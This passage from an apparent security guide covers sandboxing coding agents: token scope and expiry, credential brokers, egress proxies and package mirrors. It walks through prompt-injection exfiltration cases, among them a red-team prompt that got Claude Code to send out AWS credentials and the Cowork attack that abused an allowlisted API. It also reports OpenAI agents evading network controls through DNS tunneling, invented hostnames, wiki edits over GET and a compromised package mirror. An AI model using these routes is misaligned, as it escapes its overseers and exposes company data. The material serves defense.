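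That trade-off is still worthwhile for most companies with a coding agent. An intruder who breaks into the provider's management systems from another country has no physical access to the servers, and a large provider can limit which employees do. The trade-off is much worse for a company whose main concern is a government that can compel the provider to cooperate. It fails almost completely on networks where any stranger can contribute a server, because the person with the most reason to attack the machine has physical control of it.

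If a verifier accepts every genuine Intel or AMD chip, an attacker can impersonate a protected environment by extracting an attestation key from any one of them, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, or requiring evidence that the hardware is in a trusted cloud. Either rule limits which providers' hardware can be used. Limiting what each successful attestation releases also helps, since a token that expires in an hour is far less useful to a thief than a permanent one.

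## Short-lived credentials and credential brokers

Attestation can ensure that only approved software receives the coding agent's repository token, but it does not control where the token goes afterwards. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If an injected instruction makes the agent paste its token into a public comment, anyone who reads the comment can use the token from their own computer, where the sandbox's restrictions do not apply. A company can make a stolen token less useful or keep the token away from the agent altogether.

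### Scope, audience and expiry

OAuth, the standard most online services use to issue access tokens, offers three basic limits. A token's scope is the set of operations it permits, such as reading code or opening pull requests. Its audience is the service that should accept it, and its expiry is the time after which every service should refuse it. The issuing server can either sign these values, so that any change can be detected, or keep them in a database and give the client a random string that refers to them.

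A credential's scope is often broader than the task requires. On GitHub, permission to write a repository's contents covers both pushing a new branch and merging into the main branch, so a company needs a separate rule to protect the main branch.

A token's scopes can also grow during a task. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can reject a request if the token's scopes are too narrow, and list the scopes the request needs. The client should then ask for those scopes plus all the ones it requested earlier, so that it doesn't lose a permission it still needs. An agent that works all day can therefore end up with every permission it needed that day. Giving each task a new token limits this accumulation.

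A token's audience matters because agents connect to servers that strangers run. Suppose the coding agent also uses an outside search tool. If it sends the tool a token that the repository service would accept, the tool's owner can read the company's code. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a rule in June 2025 that clients must name the target server whenever they request a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject any token issued for another service. It also forbids a server from forwarding a token it received to another service. The server must obtain a separate token for that service.

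### Issuing a token for one task

A machine that stores a permanent password for requesting short-lived tokens still has a permanent secret to steal. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform that runs a program confirm which program it is. RFC 8693, the internet standard for token exchange, then lets the program trade that proof for a token suited to its task. For the coding agent, the process could run as follows:

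1. The harness, running outside the sandbox, asks the platform for proof of its identity. With SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, a service on the same host checks which process is asking, for instance by its user account and container image. It then returns a short-lived signed document containing the workload's name. On a rented machine, the cloud provider's identity service can do this instead.
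2. The harness sends this document to the company's token server, together with the token that the employee received at login. It requests access to one repository, with permission to push code and open pull requests.
3. The token server checks both signatures and its own rules about what this agent may do for this employee. It issues a new token that expires in ten minutes and permits only what the task needs.
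4. The harness pushes the branch and opens the pull request. The repository service checks the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry each time.
5. The token expires. If the task is still running, the harness repeats the exchange, which the token server can refuse if somebody has cancelled the task.

RFC 8693 defines the messages in this exchange but leaves it to the token server's rules to limit the new token's permissions, so a badly configured server can return a token as powerful as the employee's own. Many services also accept only tokens they issued themselves. GitHub, for example, issues one-hour tokens that the requester can restrict to chosen repositories and permissions. To request them, the company needs a private key registered with GitHub, which it must then protect.

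The exchange has to happen outside the sandbox. If the agent's shell can reach the cloud's identity service, a hijacked agent can obtain the same proof and request tokens itself. Ghosh's sandbox blocks connections to these services' addresses even if the operator has mistakenly allowed them.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 a thief used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens came from Drift, a website chatbot sold by Salesloft, and gave access to customers' Salesforce accounts, where many of them kept sales and support records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* traces the intrusion to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the thief used between March and June before getting into Drift's AWS environment and taking the tokens. CyberScoop notes that Salesloft did not explain how the thief entered that environment or why the tokens were there.

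Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the main campaign from August 8 to at least August 18. The thief exported records in bulk and searched them for further secrets, including AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data company Snowflake. Drift's email tokens also gave access to a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen counted over 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes the same number as compromised, a stronger claim than Google's original wording.

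In its timeline of the theft, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) reports that the thief first logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent two days learning how the company stored its support cases. The thief returned on August 16 to count the cases, then logged in from a new address the next day and copied the text of all of them in three minutes and 22 seconds. Customers had pasted secrets into some of the cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text and replaced them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, three days after the thief copied the cases, and notified Cloudflare on August 23.

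### How much expiry helps

Suppose a token lasts for a time *L* and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any moment in that period. If the thief then needs a time *t* to do damage, the token expires first with probability *t*/*L*, or with certainty if *t* is longer than *L*. The table gives this probability for an automated attack that takes two minutes, for the time taken to copy Cloudflare's cases, and for the 109 hours between the thief's first login to Cloudflare and the end of the copying.

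| Token lifetime | Two-minute attack | Cloudflare copy (3 min 22 s) | Whole Cloudflare operation (109 h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 3.3% | 5.6% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 0.7% | 100% |
| 90 days | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.01% | 5% |

A one-hour lifetime would have interrupted the reconnaissance, but it rarely stops a thief who already knows what to take. The calculation also overstates the benefit of short lifetimes, because thefts from agents are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. A harness often requests a token just before the agent needs it, so malicious code already in the sandbox can steal it with nearly all of its lifetime left.

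Expiry helps most when an attacker is slow to steal or use a credential, or finds a forgotten copy, such as a token in a saved log or a microVM snapshot. The publishing token that Cline failed to revoke would probably have been useless to the attacker if it had expired after an hour.

Short token lifetimes don't help if a thief can get new tokens. OAuth clients often hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for requesting new access tokens, and a thief who steals it can keep renewing access. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as desktop apps, MCP requires token servers to replace the refresh token on each use. If someone then presents an old one, the server can infer that it has been copied. In Drift's case, the thief had entered the environment where the tokens were stored, so shorter lifetimes might only have forced the thief to return for new ones.

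Short lifetimes also make agents depend on the token server. A five-minute token must be renewed 96 times in an eight-hour task, and an outage of a few minutes will interrupt every agent that uses these tokens. Ten minutes to an hour seems a reasonable range for most coding tasks, as long as the company doesn't rely on expiry to stop an automated thief.

### Tying a token to its holder

The same thief tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes this mainly to a rule that accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta sells identity software, but the rule is a Salesforce feature, and the failed attempts appeared in Okta's logs. The rule protected Okta again in the autumn, when thieves took tokens from Gainsight, another Salesforce add-on. Restricting addresses works well for a service with a fixed address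 range, but less well when many tenants share one cloud address or when the thief works from inside the agent's own sandbox.

Binding a token to a cryptographic key is more precise. RFC 8705 does this with mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which client and server both present certificates. The token server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the token. When the client connects to a service, it must prove that it has the certificate's private key, and the service checks that the certificate matches the hash, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

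RFC 9449 defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a client's key without client certificates. The client creates a key pair, and the token server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the client sends the token and a signed proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint and can refuse a proof it has seen before. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the request body, which the proof does not cover.

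Key binding would have made the Drift tokens useless without their private keys. But if Drift had stored the keys beside the tokens, the thief could have taken both. If Drift had kept the keys in hardware that signs requests but does not release keys, the thief would have needed to use Drift's own systems to sign requests.

A coding agent has the same weakness if its key is in the sandbox. An injected instruction can cause the agent to make the request itself, and the harness will sign it like any other. Key binding therefore stops an attacker from using a stolen token elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from using its token inside the sandbox.

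With either method, tokens still need a narrow scope. Cloudflare used the Drift chatbot to let website visitors contact the company, which probably did not require permission to export every support case. Without that permission, the thief would have needed another way to obtain the cases, even with a valid token and the right key.

### Confused deputies

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory. The same directory contained the company's billing file. A user gave the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority to do something the user had no authority to do.

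A hijacked coding agent is a confused deputy too, because it uses the employee's authority to follow a stranger's instruction. The repository service can verify the token but not who wrote the instruction behind the request. One remedy is to limit the token's permissions to roughly those of the least trusted person whose text the agent will read. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports from the public can work with a token that allows little more than the public can already do.

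Confused deputies also occur in the login process. An MCP server may use a single client identity to connect all its agents to an outside service. An employee approves that identity once, and the outside service remembers the approval. An attacker then registers a malicious client with the MCP server and sends the employee a link. When the employee opens it, the outside service skips its consent page because the identity is already approved, and the MCP server passes the resulting authorization code to the attacker, who can redeem it for a token. MCP therefore requires such a server to ask the user to approve each newly registered client.

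### Delegation and separate identities

An agent often hands part of its work to a sub-agent. If the coding agent starts one to look up documentation, it could pass on its own token, but that would give the sub-agent permission to push code. With RFC 8693, the coding agent can instead exchange its token for one that only permits reading the documentation. The new token can name the employee as the subject, the sub-agent as the current actor, and the coding agent as an earlier actor.

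That record helps an investigator reconstruct who asked for what, but a service cannot use it to enforce limits on the whole chain, because RFC 8693 excludes earlier actors from access decisions. Each token server therefore has to narrow the permissions when it issues the token. A scope also cannot express the purpose of a task, so a sub-agent with permission to read all documentation can read pages unrelated to the bug.

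Agents should also have identities separate from their users'. If the coding agent logs in as the employee, the repository's history attributes the agent's changes to the employee, and the company cannot revoke the agent's access without revoking the employee's. If the agent has its own identity, the company can limit it to actions that the employee may take and that company policy allows for agents.

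Separate tokens for each task make revocation easier, since the company can cancel one without interrupting other work or guessing which of several tokens leaked. How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on the kind of token. If the service checks each token with its issuer, the effect can be immediate, but every request requires a query. A service that only checks a signature will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, unless it is notified of the cancellation. The identity industry is developing a standard for such notices. Okta argues that it would have let companies cut off the Drift thief across all connected applications at once, though somebody would still have had to notice the theft.

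### The state of the standards

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, including those by automated builds. The protocol's authorization rules build on OAuth, but they are optional and apply only to servers that agents reach over the web. A server that runs on the agent's own machine normally reads its credentials from environment variables, which a hijacked shell may also be able to read.

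The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol closed some gaps for agents that use many token servers. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now check that the issuer named in a login response is the one they expected, so that a malicious token server cannot trick them into giving it another server's authorization code. They must also store their credentials separately for each issuer. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these changes add no new authorization concepts. This is mostly a strength, since companies can use identity systems they already run.

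Work on agent identity is unfinished. The Model Context Protocol roadmap (2026), last updated on November 16, acknowledges that authorization is designed for a person who can give consent in a browser, but many agents run unattended in the cloud. Existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The planned work covers DPoP, workload identity, token exchange and narrower authority for sub-agents. The group responsible is still forming, and the maintainers have postponed the next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027.

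Part of this work depends on OAuth drafts that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not finalized. One of them, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, would let a company's login system issue a signed statement that an agent can exchange for a token at another organization's service. An administrator could then approve the connection once for all employees. MCP already has a stable extension based on this draft, but the draft can still change, as can OAuth 2.1, the basis of MCP's main authorization rules.

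The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage and has not yet finished guidance for companies to follow. In February, it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes it as a set of questions and a proposed project to adapt existing identity systems to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them and is taking further comments.

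### How a credential broker works

A company can keep its tokens away from an agent without waiting for new standards. A credential broker is a component outside the sandbox that holds the real token and uses it on the agent's behalf. It works even with services that accept only an ordinary API key. Ghosh's sandbox builds the broker into the proxy that carries the agent's outgoing requests:

1. The operator gives the real token to the host, along with the exact names of the services that may receive it and the one request header in which it belongs.
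2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, which consists of a fixed prefix, the token's name and 32 hexadecimal digits. The agent's tools use the placeholder as if it were the token.
3. The agent sends a request through the proxy, which checks the destination.
4. If the destination is one of the named services, the proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder in the approved header with the real token and sends the request over a new encrypted connection. It records the token's name and the destination, but never the token itself.
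5. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. It does the same for the real token, including copies in common encodings such as base64.
6. The proxy also removes the real token from the service's response before passing the response to the agent.

The last step matters because some services repeat parts of a request in their responses, such as in error messages. To search the responses, the proxy requests them uncompressed and refuses partial responses and long-running WebSocket connections. It cannot recognize every encoding, so it would miss a token that a service returned backwards. The risk is small with an ordinary API but larger with a debugging service that returns whatever it receives.

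Decrypting the traffic requires the sandbox to trust certificates that the host creates. Ghosh makes these certificates valid only for the services that receive a token. The proxy doesn't read other encrypted connections by default, but only a placeholder could leak through them because the real token is not in the sandbox. Before the sandbox starts, the program also searches the project's files and settings for the token's value and refuses to continue if it finds a copy. It can only search for tokens that the operator has registered, so a forgotten key in a configuration file may still enter the sandbox.

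For some tools, the broker has to do more than replace a placeholder. Git can send its token base64-encoded together with a user name, so a broker that looks only for the plain placeholder would miss it. AWS clients use the secret key to sign requests but do not send the key, so the broker has to create the signature itself.

Ghosh knows of no earlier agent sandbox that lets the agent use credentials while keeping them outside the sandbox. But Abdollahi and colleagues describe the supervisor in NVIDIA's OpenShell as inserting credentials into outgoing requests, which appears to be the same technique. In their own system, Airlock, an agent that bypasses the supervisor and reaches the network still won't have the user's credentials.

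A broker concentrates secrets in one place. Drift's token store was in effect a broker's vault for hundreds of companies, and a single intrusion exposed all of it. A broker that serves only one company's agents is a smaller target, but it still needs strong isolation from the agents, and it should request short-lived tokens as needed rather than store permanent ones.

### What a broker cannot prevent

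A hijacked agent cannot steal a token held by a broker, but it can still use the token to push harmful code to its branch, open a misleading pull request or spend the company's model budget on an attacker's work. The broker inserts the real token each time because the destination and header are correct. Ghosh states that the sandbox does not evaluate what the agent sends to an allowed service, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorized services from Airlock's guarantees.

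This is still a considerable improvement. The attacker has to act while the sandbox is running, through a proxy that records each use and can limit the rate of use. The operator can end access at once by stopping the substitution, without waiting for a token to expire or a remote service to process a revocation. Ghosh's sandbox closes its outgoing connections as soon as it begins to shut down.

An attacker may be able to steal source code without the company's token, by injecting a token for their own account on the same repository service along with instructions for the agent to upload the code there. The destination is on the approved list. A broker can block this by refusing any token in the approved header except its own placeholder, but it would also have to check the web address and body of each request, because some services accept credentials there too.

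## Network segmentation and control of outgoing traffic

A credential broker selects the token for each request, but the company must also decide where the agent may send requests. Network rules keep a hijacked agent away from other internal systems, and they stop data from leaving and an attacker's commands from coming in. Mozilla's demonstration attack needed the network twice, first to fetch the attacker's code and then to give the attacker a shell. For this reason, NVIDIA's red team includes control of outgoing traffic among its few mandatory measures.

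An internal exercise described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* shows that the model itself may do little to stop data from being stolen. In February 2026 a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with a request to read a file of AWS credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. That rate applies only to this prompt, but a detector that looks for text contradicting the user's wishes will find nothing whenever the instructions come from the user. A rule against sending data to unknown addresses would still have blocked the transfer.

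### Segments and zero trust

A network segment is a group of machines that can reach each other freely but must go through a checkpoint, such as a firewall, to reach anything else. Many companies used to have one large segment, with a firewall between it and the internet. An attacker who got past the firewall could move from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) describes the alternative, zero trust, which assumes that an attacker is already on the network and so does not trust a request just because it comes from inside. A policy decision point evaluates each request, and a policy enforcement point applies the decision by opening or closing the connection. NIST compares the area behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security can move freely. Zero trust makes such areas as small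 as possible by moving the checkpoints closer to each resource.

Micro-segmentation puts each resource or small group of resources behind its own gateway. Another method leaves the network open and checks the requester's identity at each resource, but NIST warns that an intruder on an open network can still scan it or flood it with traffic. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected a port scan in its research environment and traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Micro-segmentation is therefore safer for sandboxes, though requests from them still need identity checks.

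The company could use the segments below for the coding agent. This layout assumes that the harness runs outside the sandbox and calls the model itself.

| Segment | What runs there | Connections it may open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent's shell, the working copy and the tests | To the egress proxy |
| Exit | The egress proxy | To the package registry and the repository service |
| Control | The harness, the token server and the logs | To the sandbox, the model API and the repository service |
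| Internal | Databases, production servers and employees' machines | None to the sandbox |

Each sandbox is its own network segment, so a malicious package that scans the network finds only the proxy. Any connection not listed in the table fails. Administrators usually have to set up this rule, called default-deny, themselves. *InferD* (2026), which describes decoy AI servers for studying attackers, notes that containers can open any outgoing connection by default. Container software edits the host's firewall directly, so rules that an administrator sets with a higher-level tool may not affect container traffic. The decoys rely on a kernel rule that drops every new connection from their user account to another machine, so even if a bug made a decoy follow an attacker's link, the resulting request could not leave the host.

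*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for Kubernetes, denies traffic in both directions by default and gives agents no route to the server that manages the cluster. To change anything in the cluster, an agent has to send a request to a tool server, which holds the credentials.

Zero trust protects resources that the company controls. It does little about an agent's connection to a server outside the company's control, which will accept whatever the agent sends. The company has to block that traffic before it leaves the network.

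### One outgoing connection

Suppose the coding agent's tests need a library, and the package manager in the sandbox asks for it from registry.npmjs.org. In Ghosh's sandbox, the connection goes through these steps:

1. The package manager contacts a small forwarding program inside the microVM, which passes the request to a proxy on the host over vsock. The microVM has no network card, so a program that ignores the proxy settings cannot connect to anything.
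2. The proxy looks for the name and port on its allowlist, the list of permitted destinations. It does not look up the address of an unlisted name, because the lookup would carry the name to a DNS server that an attacker may own. This prevents the agent from leaking a secret by making it part of a name.
3. If the name is listed, the proxy looks up its address once, on the host. A hijacked agent can change how names resolve inside the sandbox, but the proxy ignores those settings.
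4. The proxy refuses the connection if the address is private, belongs to the host or leads to a cloud metadata service. This prevents a permitted name from leading to an internal system.
5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked, without a second lookup. Otherwise the owner of a domain could answer the first lookup with a harmless address and the second with an internal one, a trick known as DNS rebinding.
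6. The package manager begins an encrypted TLS connection. Its first message names the server it wants. The proxy reads this name and forwards nothing unless it matches the name in the original request, which prevents a program from requesting a permitted site and then asking a shared server for a different one.

Ghosh's proxy can hold a connection to an unlisted destination for up to two minutes, instead of refusing it immediately, while a person on the host decides whether to allow it. The proxy looks up the destination's name only after the person approves.

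DNS needs this much care because many network filters overlook it. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot by tunneling through DNS, which its network filter did not cover. The ping attack on Claude Code exploited the same gap. NVIDIA recommends letting sandboxes use only designated DNS servers. This stops a sandbox from contacting an attacker's server directly, but an ordinary DNS server forwards each query to the server responsible for the domain, which may be the attacker's. The designated servers therefore also have to refuse unknown names. The Kubernetes design has the same weakness because its agents can query the cluster's DNS service.

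The metadata service is a particular danger on rented machines. Programs on the machine can reach it at a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254, and it can issue temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account. Those credentials may carry many more permissions than the company gave the agent.

Forbidden addresses are hard to recognize because the same address can be written in several ways. For example, an IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 one, so the proxy has to extract and check the IPv4 address. Automated testing found two gaps in Ghosh's address checks, both since fixed. On many cloud machines, the proxy cannot discover the host's public address because the provider translates it outside the machine. The operator has to add that address by hand, or a sandbox allowed to connect to it could reach services on the host.

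A proxy that omits one of these steps can fail even if its allowlist is sensible. TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes a proxy that approved any hostname with a trusted ending without checking that the hostname existed. OpenAI's agents made up a hostname with that ending and supplied the address themselves. Looking up the hostname outside the sandbox would have prevented this.

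An ordinary Linux machine can enforce the first step without a microVM. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) uses a firewall rule to block direct connections from the agent's user account, and runs the proxy under an account the agent cannot control. This is easier to add to an existing server, but it depends on the shared kernel, so an agent that gains full control of that kernel can remove the rule.

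### Filtering by address, domain or request

Network filters differ in how much of a connection they can see:

| Filter | What it can tell apart | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | One server from another | Different sites on the same server, and sites that change address |
| Domain name | The package registry from an unknown site | Downloading from uploading on the same site |
| Method and path | Reading one repository from writing to another | The meaning of the data in a permitted request |

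Address rules work well for a company's own servers, whose addresses rarely change, but poorly for outside services. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a tool that checks coding agents' system calls, notes that to the kernel, a package installation and a data theft are both a connection to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Address lists also need regular updates because content networks and load balancers rotate their addresses, according to *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents. An outdated list breaks legitimate work and may permit an address that now belongs to somebody else.

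Domain rules don't need updating when a site's IP addresses change, and they are easier for people to review. A company can permit "pypi.org" without knowing where it is hosted. But a domain rule permits everything the site offers, including functions the task does not need.

Rules on method and path are more precise. A web request's method specifies the kind of operation, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something, and its path identifies the item on the site. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy with an ordered list of such rules, followed by ready-made rules for common package registries and a final rule that denies everything else. The proxy returns a refusal with a reason, so a tool fails immediately instead of waiting for a reply. It can also just record what it would have refused, which lets an operator find missing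 entries before enforcing the list.

The effect of even a precise rule depends on how the destination handles requests. By convention, GET requests only read data, but no mechanism enforces this. TNW reports that OpenAI limited some agents to GET requests on most sites, and that the agents found an old wiki whose software also accepts edits through GET. A GET request can also carry stolen data in its path, so allowing only GET slows the copying of a large file but does not make access read-only.

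*Avalon-M1* reports a different gap in a set of Go programming tasks. The public service that distributes Go libraries would serve later versions of the repository the agent was supposed to repair, so an agent could download the official fix through a permitted registry. Blocking the repository by name would not have been enough, because copies under other owners' names had the same version labels.

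### Inspecting encrypted traffic

Most requests travel over TLS, so a proxy has to decrypt them, as a credential broker does, to read the method and path. This works only if the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificates.

With inspection, the company can search requests for known secrets, check which account a request uses, and permit downloads from a site while refusing uploads. It can also detect when a program names a permitted site as it opens the connection but a different one in the encrypted request. A proxy that checks the TLS name without decrypting the traffic cannot detect this mismatch. The technique can work when one content network serves both sites from the same machines, which may host thousands of sites, though some networks reject such requests.

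The privacy risk of an inspecting proxy depends on what the agent handles. The proxy has access to prompts, source code, customer records and passwords, and its logs can become another place to steal them from. If the agent runs in a confidential VM but the proxy runs on the ordinary host, inspection would expose the data that the VM was meant to hide from the cloud operator, so the proxy needs a protected environment too.

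Inspection also creates a risk, because anyone who steals the proxy's signing key can impersonate sites to every program that accepts its certificates. Ghosh's restrictions on these certificates limit this risk, and each sandbox has its own key.

Programs with pinned certificates stop working when a proxy inspects their traffic, because they accept only preset certificates and reject the proxy's. Ghosh's proxy supports only the older HTTP/1.1 protocol on connections it inspects. Whether or not it inspects the traffic, it also refuses clients that encrypt the server name in their first TLS message, which Ghosh expects to affect some tools based on the Chromium browser.

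The proxy is also complicated software that reads hostile input. Tests showed that Ghosh's proxy could approve an encrypted request to one site but forward it with another site's name in it and a real token attached. Some servers would have passed the request and the token on to that other site. Ghosh has fixed the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found two ways past the local proxy that filters Claude Code's traffic. In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisors and gVisor it uses have been dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself has failed.

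For most companies, the sensible compromise is for the proxy to inspect traffic to sites where the agent can write or log in, and to filter the rest by domain. The uninspected domains should be few, and none should accept uploads.

### Why an allowlist does not prevent data loss

Anthropic's worst proxy failure involved its own API. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and could connect only to listed domains. The list included the API because the product needs it to work. According to *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026), the security company PromptArmor showed in January that an attacker could use the API to steal files.

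The attacker hid instructions in a document, along with an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Cowork read the document, followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on its allowlist. No part of the sandbox had malfunctioned. SecurityWeek reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already described the same weakness in Claude's code interpreter.

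The design wrongly treated a domain as if it belonged to one party. The attacker and the victim were both customers of the same service, and only the account in the request distinguished them. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to its API and accepts only the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also removes the ability to make the API fetch content from elsewhere. Anthropic put it there because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The fix addresses the reported attack well, but the proxy is closer to the agent than one on the host would be, and an attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel may be able to interfere with it.

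Anthropic now regards each entry on an allowlist as a grant of everything the domain can do. The coding agent's destinations look different from this point of view:

| Permitted destination | What the task needs | What else it may allow |
|---|---|---|
| Repository service | Reading and updating one repository | Uploading code to an attacker's repository |
| Package registry | Downloading libraries | Publishing stolen files as a package |
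| Go's public module service | Downloading libraries | Contacting any server named in a library's address |
| Cloud storage domain | Downloading one dataset | Uploading to another customer's storage |
| Model API | Sending prompts | Storing files in another account |

The Go service fetches a library from wherever the library's name points, so an agent can leak stolen data by requesting a name that contains the data and points to the attacker's server. The agent never contacts that server itself. Ghosh's documentation warns about this, but the only remedy it offers is a shorter allowlist.

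Checks on accounts and paths close some of these openings, and the broker's control over tokens helps with the repository service. But the pull request still has to go out, and an attacker can receive data through it if they can read it, as anyone can when the repository is public.

### Package mirrors

A package mirror is a server inside the company that stores copies of public packages, so sandboxes do not need to contact the public registries. The company can review packages before adding them, and builds continue if a public registry fails. However, the company has to maintain the mirror, and if the agent needs a library or a security patch that the mirror lacks, the task waits until somebody adds it.

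Many mirrors avoid the delay by fetching missing packages on request, which gives the mirror its own internet connection. The agents in the OpenAI incident used such a connection in July 2026. One of them gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet. It then exploited flaws in the package mirror and reached the internet through it.

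GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the general lesson that a workload gains the reach of any permitted service it can take over. GitLab recommends four measures:

- Block the parts of the mirror that a sandbox never needs, such as its administration and token-renewal functions.
- Let the mirror connect only to the registries it copies.
- Watch for unusual traffic, which stands out because ordinary package downloads are short and repetitive.
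- Defend the mirror as if it faced the public internet.

Limiting the package mirror's outgoing connections would have helped most here, because an agent that controlled the mirror would still have been confined to a few registries. A company can go further by copying packages in advance and giving the mirror no outgoing connection. Sandboxes should also be unable to write to the mirror, because OpenAI's agents could exchange messages through a shared login without exploiting any flaw.

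A mirror usually has a private address, so it needs one exception to the address checks. The exception should cover only the mirror's address and port.

OpenAI has since added two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, and has tried to prevent compromised services from changing their own network rules. An attacker has to defeat both layers, although any service that both layers allow is still a weakness in both.

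### Cached pages and offline sandboxes

An agent that only needs to read documentation can use a cache of saved web pages. If the cache answers entirely from its own storage, no request leaves the company while the agent is working, so the agent cannot send data out by hiding it in a request. However, the agent cannot use a search engine, log in to a site or read a page that nobody saved, and the copies may be out of date.

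A service that fetches pages live is closer to a proxy than a cache. A service called WebCache gave some agents in OpenAI's research environment internet access under central controls. In May 2026, agents used it to send write requests to Hugging Face with access tokens they had found online, and set up a relay there. OpenAI now limits high-risk workloads to cached access, and decides case by case whether other workloads may fetch live pages.

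Turning off the network removes these channels. This is practical more often than it may seem, because a harness outside the sandbox can call the model and return the finished patch, as long as the company has installed the project's libraries beforehand. *Avalon-M1* disabled network access where possible, and let its other environments use one network policy for setup and a stricter one for the agent. The system confirms that the stricter policy is in force before the agent runs its first command, so the agent cannot exploit a gap between the two. A malicious package can still use the network during setup, so the company should add secrets and private data only afterwards.

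An offline agent cannot install a library it did not expect to need, test against a live service or look up an unfamiliar error. It can still put a harmful change in its patch, as NVIDIA's red team showed with Codex.

### What restrictions cost in practice

Davidovich and colleagues measured how restrictions affect 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy limited network access to 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks they confirmed were still possible under this policy, the agents' average success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent.

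Most of the drop in success came from removing administrator rights, which alone reduced it to 66.9 percent. The allowlist and the remaining restrictions together lowered it by another 1.8 points. The reference solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks needed network access to a total of 30 domains, and the allowlist covered nine of them. Still, the network rules alone made only one task impossible, because for the others an agent could get an equivalent package from a permitted source.

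Agents spent considerable effort finding these alternatives. About a quarter of the runs with complete records under the strictest policy included a blocked connection, and those runs averaged 10.5 blocked attempts each. Successful runs used 26 percent more tokens than successful runs of the same task without restrictions, though this figure again reflects the whole policy. The experiment did not test whether the allowlist would stop an attacker. An agent that keeps looking for another source of a package may also keep looking for another way to send data, so a longer allowlist gives a hijacked agent more destinations to try.

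### Limits on outgoing volume

When a destination has to stay open, the company can limit how much data the agent sends to it, which is Lampson's idea of restricting a channel's capacity. Suppose a job makes 500 package requests of about 1 KB each, or 0.5 MB in total, and the company stops any job that sends more than 1 MB. An access token would still fit easily within that limit, but copying 50 MB of compressed source code would take at least 50 jobs, which gives the company time to notice.

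The limit works less well if the harness runs inside the sandbox, because the harness resends the growing prompt with every model call. At an average of 250 KB per prompt, 200 calls send 50 MB, as much as the entire source code. The company should therefore set a separate limit for each destination and count traffic across jobs, so that an attacker cannot avoid the limit by spreading a theft over many jobs.

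Legitimate work sometimes exceeds any fixed limit, for example when a task adds a large test file. An alarm that pauses the job for review interrupts less work than a hard limit, but data may leave before anyone responds. OpenAI's new controls include both blocking rules and detection of unusual volumes. A small team could reasonably start with a low hard limit on unfamiliar destinations and an alarm on the repository service.

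## Checking each action against a policy

The company wants its coding agent to open pull requests but never merge them. Network filters can separate downloads from uploads on the same site, but that doesn't distinguish opening a pull request from merging one, because both are writes to the repository service. To enforce the rule, a component outside the agent has to check each action against a policy before the action takes effect.

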